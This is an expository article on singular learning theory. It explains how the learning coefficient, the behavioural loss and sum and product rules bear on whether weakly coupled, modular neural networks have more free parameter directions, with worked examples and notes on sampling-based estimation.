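# Weak coupling between neural network components as a source of free parameter directions

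## Free parameter directions and the learning coefficient

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes them until the function does well on some data. Usually more than one setting of the parameters does well. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour, and it measures how many there are. It raises the question of whether a network made of loosely connected parts has more settings that do the same job than a network in which every part is connected to every other. The theory ties the number of such settings to the solutions a learner ends up with, so if loosely connected networks have more of them, training may tend to produce networks that can be separated into parts. Researchers who want to know what a network computes could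 then study the parts one at a time.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) argues that weaker coupling between a network's components probably gives its parameters more free directions, all else being equal. The paper presents this argument as heuristic. Following it requires a way to count the freedom in a network's parameters, and the obvious ways of counting are wrong.

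### Loss and free directions

The vector θ lists all N of a network's parameters. The loss L(θ) is a number that is small when the network does well. A free direction is a direction in parameter space along which the loss stays at its minimum. Degeneracy means that many parameter settings give the same, or nearly the same, behaviour.

Some free directions come from the architecture alone. A ReLU neuron passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so doubling every weight going into it and halving every weight coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, have more free directions of this kind. Only the product of a head's value matrix and output matrix affects the result, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them changes nothing. For a head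 of width 64, this gives 64², or 4,096, free directions. Every transformer of that shape has them, whatever it has learned, so they do not help to tell one solution from another, and the free directions that matter here are the ones that depend on what the network has learned.

The training loss is an awkward thing to count them on. Two networks can reach the same average loss while making different mistakes, and the count would lump them together. Trained networks also seldom sit exactly at a minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues get round both problems with a behavioural loss, which compares a changed network with the original network and leaves the labels out of it. If θ₀ is the original setting and f(x; θ) is the output on input x, then

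L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)‖²,

where the sum runs over the n training inputs. This is zero at θ₀ by construction, and it is zero elsewhere only if the network gives the same outputs on all of the training data. Nobody trains on it. The squared difference is a matter of convenience, too: for a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a distance between probability distributions may suit better.

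### Volume and the learning coefficient

Choose a small loss cutoff ε and let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters, within some bounded region around the minimum, whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε). The learning coefficient λ is the exponent of that shrinkage. In the simplest case V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, and in general

λ = lim ε · d/dε log V(ε), as ε → 0.

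A lower λ means the volume falls off more slowly, so more parameter settings remain at any strict cutoff. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time an already small error is halved. They also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters V(ε) but not λ. A measure of freedom should have this property, since otherwise reparameterizing the network could change the result.

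For a single parameter w with loss w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Neither loss has a free direction, since any movement away from zero raises it, but at ε = 0.0001 the interval is 0.02 long for w² and 0.2 long for the flatter w⁴.

Now take three parameters, each confined between −1 and 1, and the loss w₁². The parameters w₂ and w₃ do not appear, so the volume is 2√ε × 2 × 2 = 8√ε and λ is again 1/2. Each parameter that adds a square to the loss contributes one half to λ, and each parameter that drops out contributes nothing. If N_free of the N parameters drop out and the rest all enter as squares, then

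λ = (N − N_free)/2.

The learning coefficient can also be expressed as an effective parameter count, which is twice its value. In the example, the effective count is 1, while the nominal count is 3.

A small network studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) illustrates the formula. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, and it compresses six input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. In one solution, five of the features form a pentagon in the plane and the sixth is unused. In another, all six form a hexagon. The hexagon has one free direction, rotation of the plane, so λ = (18 − 1)/2 = 8.5. The pentagon has the same free rotation, and the unused feature's two weights and bias are also free, so λ = (18 − 4)/2 = 7. The pentagon has a higher loss, 0.069 compared with 0.048 for the hexagon.

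### When free directions interfere

The formula fails when moving along one free direction stops another from being free. Take the loss w₁²w₂², which has two parameters. Starting from the origin, changing either parameter alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. The zero-loss settings therefore form a cross rather than a plane, and the free directions are said to interact. Counting both directions as free gives N_free = 2 and λ = 0, which would mean that the loss depends on neither parameter.

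The true effective parameter count comes from the area of the region where |w₁w₂| < √ε. Inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, this area is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent of ε is 1/2, so the effective parameter count is 1, and the two free directions together reduce the count by one. Bushnaq and colleagues use this loss as their extreme case of interaction, and note that for intermediate losses two free directions reduce the count by between one and two. Their case for modular networks rests on this difference, because free directions that interact less reduce a network's effective parameter count more.

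The area also contains a logarithm, which ordinary power laws lack. Watanabe's general result is that

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where the whole number m is the multiplicity. For w₁² in the same square the area is 4√ε and m = 1; for the cross m = 2. The exponents agree, but the cross has somewhat more room, by a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks.

This formula relies on Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolving singularities, which guarantees a change of coordinates that locally turns any analytic loss into a product of powers. If the loss becomes u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) ⋯ and the change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor of u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) ⋯, then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hᵢ + 1)/(2kᵢ), and m is the number of ratios that tie for smallest. The cross needs no change of coordinates, and both its ratios are 1/2. For w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the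 loss into u²(1 + v²) and stretches volume by a factor of u. The ratio is therefore (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the half-per-square rule.

Such coordinates are hard to find for a real network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives a procedure that finishes in finitely many steps for any polynomial in two parameters. Beyond that, exact values are known for only a few models, including mixture models, some shallow networks and deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them.

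### The Hessian and its rank

When every parameter that matters enters the loss as a square, the learning coefficient λ is half the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The rank can be computed with ordinary linear algebra. At a minimum of the loss, it is the number of independent directions in which the loss has nonzero curvature. For the behavioural loss, this is the number of independent ways in which a tiny step in the parameters changes the outputs on the training data, to first order.

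In general, half the rank of the Hessian is only a lower bound on the learning coefficient. Every free direction has zero curvature, but some directions with zero curvature are not free. For example, the loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, yet it increases when w moves away from 0. Near a minimum, suitable coordinates turn the loss into a sum of r squares, where r is the rank, plus a function of the other coordinates. The squares contribute r/2 to the learning coefficient. Because the remaining function depends on separate parameters, its learning coefficient is added to r/2. This extra term is zero if the function is zero everywhere near the minimum, and positive otherwise.

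| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | λ | Multiplicity | Half the Hessian's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| w₁² (w₂, w₃ absent) | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

The row for w₁²w₂² is the problem case because the Hessian is zero at the centre of the cross, so it does not show that the two free directions interact. A researcher who compared a modular and a dense network by Hessian rank alone could miss this interaction.

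Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, shows that for some networks λ is at most r/2 plus an explicit term that depends on the weights attached to hidden units the task does not require. The smallest linear example is a network that computes abx when the correct output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to a²b², so the zero-loss set is again a cross, and the bound of 0 + 1/2 equals the true λ. With two or more inputs, the bound can exceed the true value.

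### Why low λ might attract a learner

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior spread over all parameter settings and, after n data points, multiplies the weight of each setting by exp(−nL(θ)). The free energy of the neighbourhood of a minimum is minus the logarithm of the total weight in it. For large n it is approximately nL + λ log n, with a smaller correction of −(m − 1) log log n. Lower free energy means higher probability, so if two minima have equal loss, the one with lower λ is more probable by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 data points and a difference of 1.5, that factor is a million. If the losses differ, the minimum with lower loss is more probable once n is large enough, however large the gap in λ. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, follows one path downhill using small batches of data and does not weigh one region against another,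 so it is not exactly a Bayesian learner. Lau and colleagues say that the role of λ in what a learner favours is rigorous only for Bayesian learners.

Some evidence suggests that gradient descent also favours solutions with low λ. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum when training ResNet18, an image classifier, were associated with lower estimates of λ and better test accuracy. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that gradient descent with added random noise is pulled from parts of the set of minima with few free dimensions towards parts with more, although it finds little reason in advance to expect gradient methods to favour degenerate solutions. The result requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and it assumes a simpler form of noise than ordinary training has. The inference from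 "the posterior favours low λ" to "training finds low λ" is therefore plausible but unproved.

The free energy formula concerns the training loss, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues count free directions using the behavioural loss, which is stricter and so gives an equal or higher λ. The two values agree when a network fits its task exactly, but can differ when it does not. A solution can also have low λ without being simple in any everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that outputs w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. The lookup table, at w = 0, has λ = 1/16, while the identity, at w = 1, has λ = 1/2. At equal loss, a Bayesian learner with this model would favour the lookup table, simply because the parameter enters as w⁸. Whether modular solutions have low λ likewise depends on the architecture.

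### Estimating λ by sampling

For a trained network of any size nobody can compute V(ε) directly. The standard method, from Lau and colleagues, is to jiggle the parameters around the trained setting θ₀ and see how much the loss rises. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(θ) over the samples − L(θ₀)),

where the samples come from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²). The number β is an inverse temperature, which theory sets at 1/log n, and γ is the strength of a tether that keeps the samples near θ₀. The toy losses show why this works. Write t for nβ and leave the tether off. Samples weighted by exp(−tw²) have an average loss of 1/(2t), and multiplying by t gives 1/2. With w⁴ the average is 1/(4t), and the answer is 1/4.

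Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small batch, pulls them slightly back towards θ₀, and adds random noise. They discard the early steps and average the losses over the remaining ones. On deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true λ is known, the estimates are close to the true value.

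It is unclear why stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) can accurately estimate the learning coefficient λ of deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual proofs of convergence require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly far from the minimum. A deep linear network with k layers has a loss of degree 2k, so its gradient violates this condition when there are two or more layers. They tested five samplers against known values of λ. At the step sizes where plain SGLD's average error was near zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, did best.

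Their most worrying finding for comparisons of modular and dense networks is that the error in estimating λ depends on degeneracy itself. Plain SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate minima and was accurate at more typical ones, while the RMSProp variant overestimated it at the typical ones. So an apparent difference in λ between two networks could come partly from the sampler. Many comparisons only need the estimates to be in the right order. The RMSProp variant and a similar sampler based on the Adam optimiser ordered them more reliably than the other three samplers, and over a wider range of step sizes.

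The estimate of λ also depends on the sampler's settings. A large nβ keeps the samples local but slows their exploration, while a small one risks letting them escape into a different basin (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). In practice, researchers sweep over step size, nβ and γ until the loss along the sampling path looks stable. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes such a sweep, which rejects runs that spike or fail to level off, and leaves its robustness as an open question. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), calibrated sampling gave a λ of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network, while a run with settings fixed in advance gave 157 ± 57. When the sampling covered only the weights of one dead unit, a part of the network that does nothing, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for the true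 λ, and no setting corrected it.

Negative values also appear when θ₀ is not a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the case of a linear loss with gradient g. The samples drift downhill, their average loss falls below L(θ₀), and the estimate is −t²h²‖g‖², where h is the radius the tether allows. This value reflects the slope and the tether, not degeneracy. Cai instead uses the variance of the loss along the sampling path, which needs no reference value, and subtracts the part caused by batch noise. In one set of small image classifiers, that part made up 77.5% of the raw variance midway through training. The behavioural loss avoids the reference-value problem because its minimum is exactly zero, at θ₀, but it does not solve the problems with temperature or step size.

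For language models, the absolute values of λ estimates are not believable. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for the Pythia family of open language models and obtained values in the hundreds for networks with millions to billions of parameters. They could not sample stably at β = 1/log n, so they used nβ = 30. As an independent check, they rounded the weights to coarser and coarser grids until the loss rose by 0.5. Over long stretches of training, the number of grid levels a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² of 0.98 or more), for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. This is good support for using the estimates to compare one model with itself at different times, though both quantities mostly rise during training, and some of the fit may reflect that alone. It does not justify reading 2λ̂ as a literal parameter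 count. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports sampling paths that went well outside the local neighbourhood, and treats its results as responses to finite disturbances rather than measurements of λ.

### Modules, coupling weights and mediating variables

A network with two loosely connected parts, or modules, can be drawn as two columns of circles side by side. Each circle is an activation, the value that one unit of the network takes on a given input. Each arrow between circles is a weight, and the arrows within a column run upwards from the inputs at the bottom to the outputs at the top. The left column and its weights form one module, M₁, and the right column and its weights form another, M₂. A single arrow runs from a circle halfway up the left column to a circle in the right one. This arrow is a coupling weight,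 which connects activations in different modules. The circle it starts from is a mediating variable, an activation in M₁ that M₂ takes as input.

The parameters then fall into three groups: those inside M₁, those inside M₂, and the coupling weights. A connection missing from the drawing is still a parameter, with value zero. In a layer that maps 100 activations to 100 others, with each module holding half of them on both sides, 5,000 of the 10,000 weights are coupling weights, even if the modules exchange nothing. Any argument about free parameter directions in modular networks has to account for what happens when those weights become nonzero.

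The drawing also shows how a connection can remove a free direction. Suppose a change to the weights inside M₁ alters the mediating variable but not M₁'s own outputs. Without the crossing arrow, this change does not affect the behavioural loss. With the arrow, M₂ receives a different value, its outputs shift, and the loss rises.

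## Two submodels that share no parameters, and two in series

Without the crossing arrow, the drawing shows two separate networks. M₁ maps inputs x₁ to outputs using parameters θ₁, and M₂ maps inputs x₂ to outputs using parameters θ₂. The output of the whole network is the two lists of outputs concatenated. This case is the most favourable to the claim that weak coupling leaves more freedom, and its learning coefficient can be calculated exactly.

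### Separate outputs

Write Δ₁ for the change in M₁'s outputs when θ₁ moves away from its original setting, and Δ₂ for the change in M₂'s outputs when θ₂ moves. The squared length of two vectors placed end to end is the sum of their squared lengths, so the behavioural loss is

L_B = (1/n) Σ (‖Δ₁‖² + ‖Δ₂‖²) = L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂).

Each training example contributes one loss term from M₁ and one from M₂, and no term contains parameters from both modules. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the loss splits into one part for each module. This holds however correlated the inputs are, even if x₁ and x₂ are the same input.

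Free directions in different modules therefore do not interact. Moving θ₁ along a free direction keeps L₁ at zero and does not affect L₂, so the free directions in θ₂ stay free. But a list of free directions does not determine λ, because λ also depends on quartic terms and on crossings inside each module. To find λ, we need a rule about volumes.

### The sum rule

If L₁ + L₂ is below ε, then L₁ and L₂ are each below ε, since neither can be negative. Conversely, if each is below ε/2, their sum is below ε. The volume V(ε) for the whole network therefore lies between two products:

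V₁(ε/2) · V₂(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε) · V₂(ε).

Each module's volume behaves like ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) with its own λ and m, and halving ε only multiplies it by a constant in the limit. Both ends of the inequality therefore shrink in the same way, and V(ε) must shrink with them:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1.

The multiplicities lose one because m − 1 is the power of the logarithm, and it is the powers that add.

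Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves the same rule with an integral that also appears in Bayesian learning. Let Z(t) be the integral of exp(−tL(θ)) over all parameter settings, where t plays the part of the number of data points. Minus its logarithm is the free energy, so for large t,

log Z(t) = −λ log t + (m − 1) log log t + a bounded term.

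When L = L₁ + L₂, the exponential is a product of a function of θ₁ and a function of θ₂, so the integral factorises into Z₁(t) · Z₂(t) and its logarithm is a sum. The coefficients of log t add to give λ₁ + λ₂, and those of log log t add to give (m₁ − 1) + (m₂ − 1). A Bayesian learner whose prior treats the modules as independent would in effect be solving two unrelated problems.

Lin's proof assumes analytic losses and a bounded region in which any allowed θ₁ can be paired with any allowed θ₂. The result still holds if the prior links the two modules' parameters, as long as the prior is smooth and positive, because Lin also shows that multiplying by a smooth, positive function changes neither λ nor m.

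Lin's paper states the rule with numbers twice as large as those used here. Lin starts from a list of functions whose squares add up to the loss, and attaches a threshold to the list (strictly, to the ideal it generates, which is everything obtainable by multiplying the functions by other analytic functions and adding). The definition puts a factor of one half in an exponent, which makes the threshold 2λ. For the loss w², the list is w, Lin's threshold is 1, and λ is 1/2. Lin's threshold is therefore the effective parameter count, and in that form the rule is that effective parameter counts add. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, restate the rule without the half, so their threshold is λ itself. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, uses the same convention and extends the rule to any number of separate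 blocks.

Bushnaq and colleagues express the result in degrees of freedom, meaning the nominal parameter count minus the effective one. Both counts add across the submodels, so the degrees of freedom do too.

### An example with numbers

This example uses two small linear networks, each with one hidden layer and no biases. M₁ has three inputs, one hidden unit and three outputs, so it has six weights, and it computes a nonzero map. Its only free direction comes from rescaling the hidden unit, so λ₁ = (6 − 1)/2 = 5/2 and m₁ = 1.

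M₂ has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and so eight weights. Suppose it has to compute a rank-one map, for which one hidden unit would be enough. When the spare unit's weights are all zero, Aoyagi's formula for linear networks gives λ₂ = 2 and m₂ = 2. These values follow from the sum rule. In suitable coordinates, the loss behaves like three squares plus one cross of the form w₁²w₂², and does not depend on the remaining three coordinates. The squares contribute 3/2 to λ₂, and the cross contributes the other 1/2 and the multiplicity of 2.

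Side by side, the two networks have 14 weights, λ = 9/2 and m = 2. The effective parameter count is 9, which leaves five degrees of freedom, one from M₁ and four from M₂. Lau and colleagues interpret λ in terms of bits. Under that interpretation, each halving of a small error requires about 2.5 extra bits to specify M₁, 2 to specify M₂ and 4.5 to specify both.

Aoyagi shows that biases raise λ by half the number of outputs. Giving M₁ one hidden bias and three output biases therefore adds 3/2 to λ. The hidden bias adds nothing, because the output biases can cancel its effect.

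The calculation above counts only the weights inside the modules. A fully connected network with the same five inputs, three hidden units and five outputs has 30 weights, and the calculation holds the other 16, the coupling weights, at zero. If they can also vary, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 19/2 for the same input-output map, and the effective parameter count rises from 9 to 19. The coupling weights add ten effective parameters and six degrees of freedom, so they contribute more here than all the weights inside the modules. Bushnaq and colleagues state that their argument does not determine how large this contribution is.

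### One shared output

Now let both modules write to the same outputs, so that the network computes M₁ + M₂. The loss gains a cross-term:

L = L₁ + L₂ + 2C, where C = (1/n) Σ Δ₁ · Δ₂.

Correlations between the modules' outputs now matter, because if M₂'s outputs fall by exactly as much as M₁'s rise, the network's output does not change.

Two comparison results in Lin's paper show how much the cross-term can affect λ and its multiplicity. If a loss g is everywhere at least c times a loss f, for some positive constant c, then g's λ is at least as large as f's. This is because f is below ε/c wherever g is below ε, so the low-loss volume of g at cutoff ε is no larger than that of f at cutoff ε/c. Dividing the cutoff by a constant changes the volume only by a constant factor. If each loss is at least a positive constant times the other, they have the same λ and multiplicity.

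One of the two bounds always holds. For any two numbers, (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², so L is at most 2(L₁ + L₂). Sharing an output can therefore lower λ below λ₁ + λ₂ but cannot raise it above that sum.

The other bound needs an assumption. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C is at least −√(L₁L₂), and it reaches this value when the two output changes are exactly opposite in direction. Suppose that they never come close to that, in the sense that C ≥ −ρ√(L₁L₂) for some fixed ρ below 1 and all small parameter changes. Because 2√(L₁L₂) is at most L₁ + L₂,

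L ≥ (1 − ρ)(L₁ + L₂).

The loss is then comparable to the sum in both directions, and the sum rule survives.

In a small example, correlation between two modules does not affect λ until it is perfect. Suppose M₁ changes the output by w₁x₁ and M₂ changes it by w₂x₂, with both inputs scaled to have a mean square of 1. If the average of x₁x₂ is r, the loss is w₁² + w₂² + 2r·w₁w₂. For r = 0.99 this is between 0.01 and 1.99 times w₁² + w₂², so λ is still 1. At r = 1 the loss becomes (w₁ + w₂)², which has a free direction along w₁ = −w₂, and λ drops to 1/2. The area where the loss is below a cutoff ε changes much less abruptly. At ε = 0.0001 it is about 0.0003 for r = 0, 0.0022 for r = 0.99, and 0.04 for r = 1 if both weights are restricted to between −1 and 1. Two modules that nearly cancel can therefore have considerable freedom in practice that λ does not measure, because λ is defined in the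 limit as ε goes to 0.

Exact cancellation can also occur in ordinary networks. If each module ends in a bias, raising M₁'s bias and lowering M₂'s by the same amount leaves their sum unchanged for every input. This gives one free direction per shared output, and each lowers λ by one half if nothing else cancels. The same can happen in larger networks when two components can perform the same function.

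Even outputs placed end to end can be coupled this way if they pass through a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two modules that produce separate scores can raise all of them together without changing the loss. Aoyagi proves that a squared-error loss on the probabilities has the same λ as one on the differences between scores. This coupling matters for applying the sum rule to language models, which end in a softmax.

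Aoyagi also applies additivity inside a single network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The method segments the input space by which units are active, divides the hidden units into groups, treats each group as a linear network, and adds the groups' coefficients to get λ. The groups contribute to the same outputs, so this assumes that their contributions don't cancel. That assumption is reasonable because units that switch on in different places usually produce different functions. But a unit active on positive inputs and another active on negative inputs can together reproduce the contribution of a third that is active everywhere, so a network containing all three would need separate treatment.

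### Two submodels in series

The other simple arrangement puts one submodel after the other. Let M₁ multiply its input by w₁ and M₂ multiply the result by w₂, so that the network computes f = w₁w₂x, and let the correct output be zero. With x scaled to have a mean square of 1, the loss is

L = w₁²w₂².

This is the cross again. The submodels share no parameters, but whether one submodel's parameter is free depends on the other's. If w₂ = 0, M₂ blocks M₁'s output, so w₁ is free. If w₁ = 0, nothing reaches M₂, so w₂ is free.

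Lin's rule for products gives λ. It uses the integral of L^(−z) over the parameters, which is finite for small z and first diverges at z = λ. (The more volume there is at low loss, the sooner the integral diverges.) For the loss w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the integral is 2/(1 − 2z), which diverges at z = 1/2 as it should. When the loss is a product of two losses with separate parameters, this integral factorises, just as Z(t) did for a sum. For w₁²w₂² it is

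(2/(1 − 2z)) · (2/(1 − 2z)) = 4/(1 − 2z)².

It diverges at z = 1/2, so λ = 1/2. The exponent 2 in the denominator is the multiplicity, so m = 2. In general, the λ of a product is the smaller of its two factors' λ's, and if they are equal, the multiplicities add. A product is small whenever either factor is small, so the more degenerate factor sets the rate at which the volume shrinks.

At ε = 0.0001, with both weights between −1 and 1, the area formula for the cross gives 0.04 · (1 + log 100), or about 0.22. If the loss were w₁² alone, the area would be 0.04. For two separate weights, with loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of radius 0.01 with an area of about 0.0003, so the series network's area is about 700 times as large.

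For k weights in series with target zero, the product rule gives λ = 1/2 and m = k, so the effective parameter count is 1 for any k. But at the same cutoff, the low-loss settings make up 1% of the available range for one weight, 5.6% for two and 16% for three. All of that growth comes from the logarithms, which the effective parameter count leaves out.

### The crossing point

Suppose a network has ten parameters, and two one-dimensional valleys cross as in w₁²w₂², with the other eight parameters entering as squares. The sum and product rules then give λ = 1/2 + 8/2 = 9/2 at the crossing, so the effective parameter count there is 9, the same as in either valley away from it. An online essay, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, gives 9 in a valley but 8 at a crossing in its rough summary of the theory, because it counts the crossing as two free directions and subtracts two.

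The crossing does have a higher multiplicity, 2 instead of 1, and so a little more volume nearby. Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will eventually concentrate at the most degenerate points. The essay makes a better point when it objects that this prediction depends heavily on infinite data and an analytic loss. For the cross, the areas show the dependence on data. The small square around the centre where both weights are within 0.1 of zero is 1% of the full square. It contains 18% of the low-loss area at ε = 0.0001, and its share grows as the cutoff tightens, but only to 69% at ε = 10⁻¹². A learner with a realistic amount of data would spend much of its time on the arms, where one weight is free and the other affects the loss in the ordinary way.

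Series connections also make it hard to say how much freedom one part has on its own. The λ of w₁ is 0 when w₂ is frozen at zero, because w₁ is then free, but 1/2 when w₂ is frozen at 0.5. Ferry and colleagues find the same dependence in low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a network by freezing its weight matrix and training a product of two thin matrices to add to it. Using a linear approximation to the frozen network, they show that the λ of the trained matrices depends on the surrounding layers as well as on the matrices' own shape. The parts therefore have no fixed λ values that a sum rule could add up.

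Reusing the same weights in series can reduce λ further. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* includes networks that apply the same two-by-two weight matrix, built from two parameters, at every layer and square the activations in between. Where both parameters are zero, λ is exactly 3/4 for one layer, 1/4 for two and 3/124 for five. With one fixed choice of estimator settings, the sampling estimate was 10% too low for one layer and 75% too low for five.

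### Fractional counts

The product rule can also give counts that are not whole numbers. Suppose M₂ multiplies the input by w₂ and squares the result, and M₁ then multiplies that by w₁, so the network computes w₁w₂²x². With the input suitably scaled and a target of zero, the loss is w₁²w₂⁴. The λ of w₁² is 1/2 and that of w₂⁴ is 1/4, so the λ of the product is 1/4. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) uses this loss to show how much the scaling of volume can differ from what the parameter count suggests. The area where the loss is below ε shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/4), compared with ε for w₁² + w₂².

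The effective parameter count is 1/2, so the two free directions, which still form a cross, remove 1.5 parameters. This is one of the intermediate cases between full interaction and none that Bushnaq and colleagues mention. Replacing w₂⁴ with a higher even power w₂^(2k) gives an effective count of 1/k, so the two directions remove 2 − 1/k parameters, which approaches but never reaches 2 as k grows. An interaction is mild in this sense if the loss stays very flat when both weights are small but nonzero.

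### Separate, coupled and unused weights

The table below compares the two-weight networks. The last column is the area, out of a total of 4, where the loss is below 0.0001.

| Network | Loss | λ | Multiplicity | Effective parameter count | Low-loss area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.0003 |
| Shared output, identical inputs | (w₁ + w₂)² | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
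| Only w₁ affects the output | w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| In series | w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0.22 |
| In series, with squaring | w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.76 |
| Neither weight affects the output | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 4 |

The network with the most separation has the highest λ in the table. This is consistent with the sum rule, which only gives the total λ for two separate parts once the λ of each is known. The rule does not imply that separate parts have a lower total than connected ones, and in these examples connecting the parts lowers the total.

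Coupling can raise or lower λ, depending on the starting point. Suppose that M₁ has a parameter u and M₂ a parameter v, and that neither affects the loss. If a new connection adds the term u²v², the two free directions begin to interact, and λ rises by 1/2. If the loss is instead w₁² + w₂², where neither weight is free, and rewiring the network changes it to w₁²w₂², the final loss has the same form as in the first case, but λ falls by 1/2.

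Bushnaq and colleagues have in mind the first situation, where the free directions exist before the modules are connected. Lin's comparison result supports their argument in that case, because λ cannot fall if a connection only adds a nonnegative term to the loss. The result does not cover the series network, where the connection replaces a sum with a product and creates free directions that the separate weights never had. Anyone arguing that modular networks are more degenerate therefore has to show that the connections between modules mostly disturb freedom that already exists inside them, and that they do not create as much new freedom.

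## A layer that passes on only a few variables

Some free directions exist within a single network, and the simplest come from redundancy within a layer. For example, a layer may have ten activations but only three independent variables, because the other seven activations are fixed linear combinations of the first three on every training input. Many different settings of the weights applied to these activations then produce the same outputs on those inputs.

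### Unused directions

Write a(x) for the layer's d activations on input x, and W for the weight matrix leading to the next layer, which has d′ units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the activations, called its preactivation, and then applies its nonlinearity. The preactivations are

p(x) = W a(x).

A bias fits this formula as a weight on an extra activation that always equals 1.

Suppose the activations obey a linear relation, c₁a₁ + … + c_d a_d = 0, on every training input. Adding a multiple of the vector c to any row of W then changes that row's preactivation by zero. Since W has d′ rows, each such relation gives d′ free directions. If the activations span r dimensions on the data, they obey d − r independent relations, and the number of free directions is

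(d − r) × d′.

With d = 10, r = 3 and d′ = 10, 70 of the 100 parameter directions in W are free. These directions are combinations of weights, but they become individual weights if the layer's coordinates are rotated so that three axes carry all the signal. In those coordinates, 70 of the 100 entries of W multiply zero.

The result is exact for any nonlinearity, because the nonlinearity receives only p(x). If p(x) stays the same on every training input, so does everything computed from it, however many layers follow. The 70 combinations can change independently and by any amount, so they form a 70-dimensional plane on which the behavioural loss is zero. Near this plane the loss grows at most as the square of the distance from it, so by Lin's comparison result, λ for the whole network is at most (N − 70)/2. The redundancy therefore lowers the effective parameter count by at least 70.

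The plane applies when the earlier weights are fixed. If they change so that the activations span a fourth dimension, ten of the 70 directions stop being free. Moving along free directions in earlier layers can therefore change which directions are free in this one, so adding up separate counts for each layer may give the wrong total.

A narrow layer earlier in the network can cause the redundancy. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) gives a formula for the Hessian rank of linear networks. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the rank is 51 when the narrowest layer has three units and 100 when no layer has fewer than ten. But a nonlinearity can expand a few variables into more dimensions. If a single variable feeds ten ReLU neurons with different thresholds, their activations are generally linearly independent, so the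 weights applied to them have none of this freedom. The count applies where a weight matrix acts on the few variables directly, before a nonlinearity.

ReLU neurons can also have more freedom than the formula gives. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) prove that, under mild conditions, a neuron's weights are not unique if the activations it receives lie in a lower-dimensional flat space on the inputs where the neuron is on. On all other inputs, the neuron only has to stay off. Their list includes two similar cases. If a neuron is never on, all its incoming weights can change slightly without any effect. If two neurons in adjacent layers are never on together, the weight between them is free.

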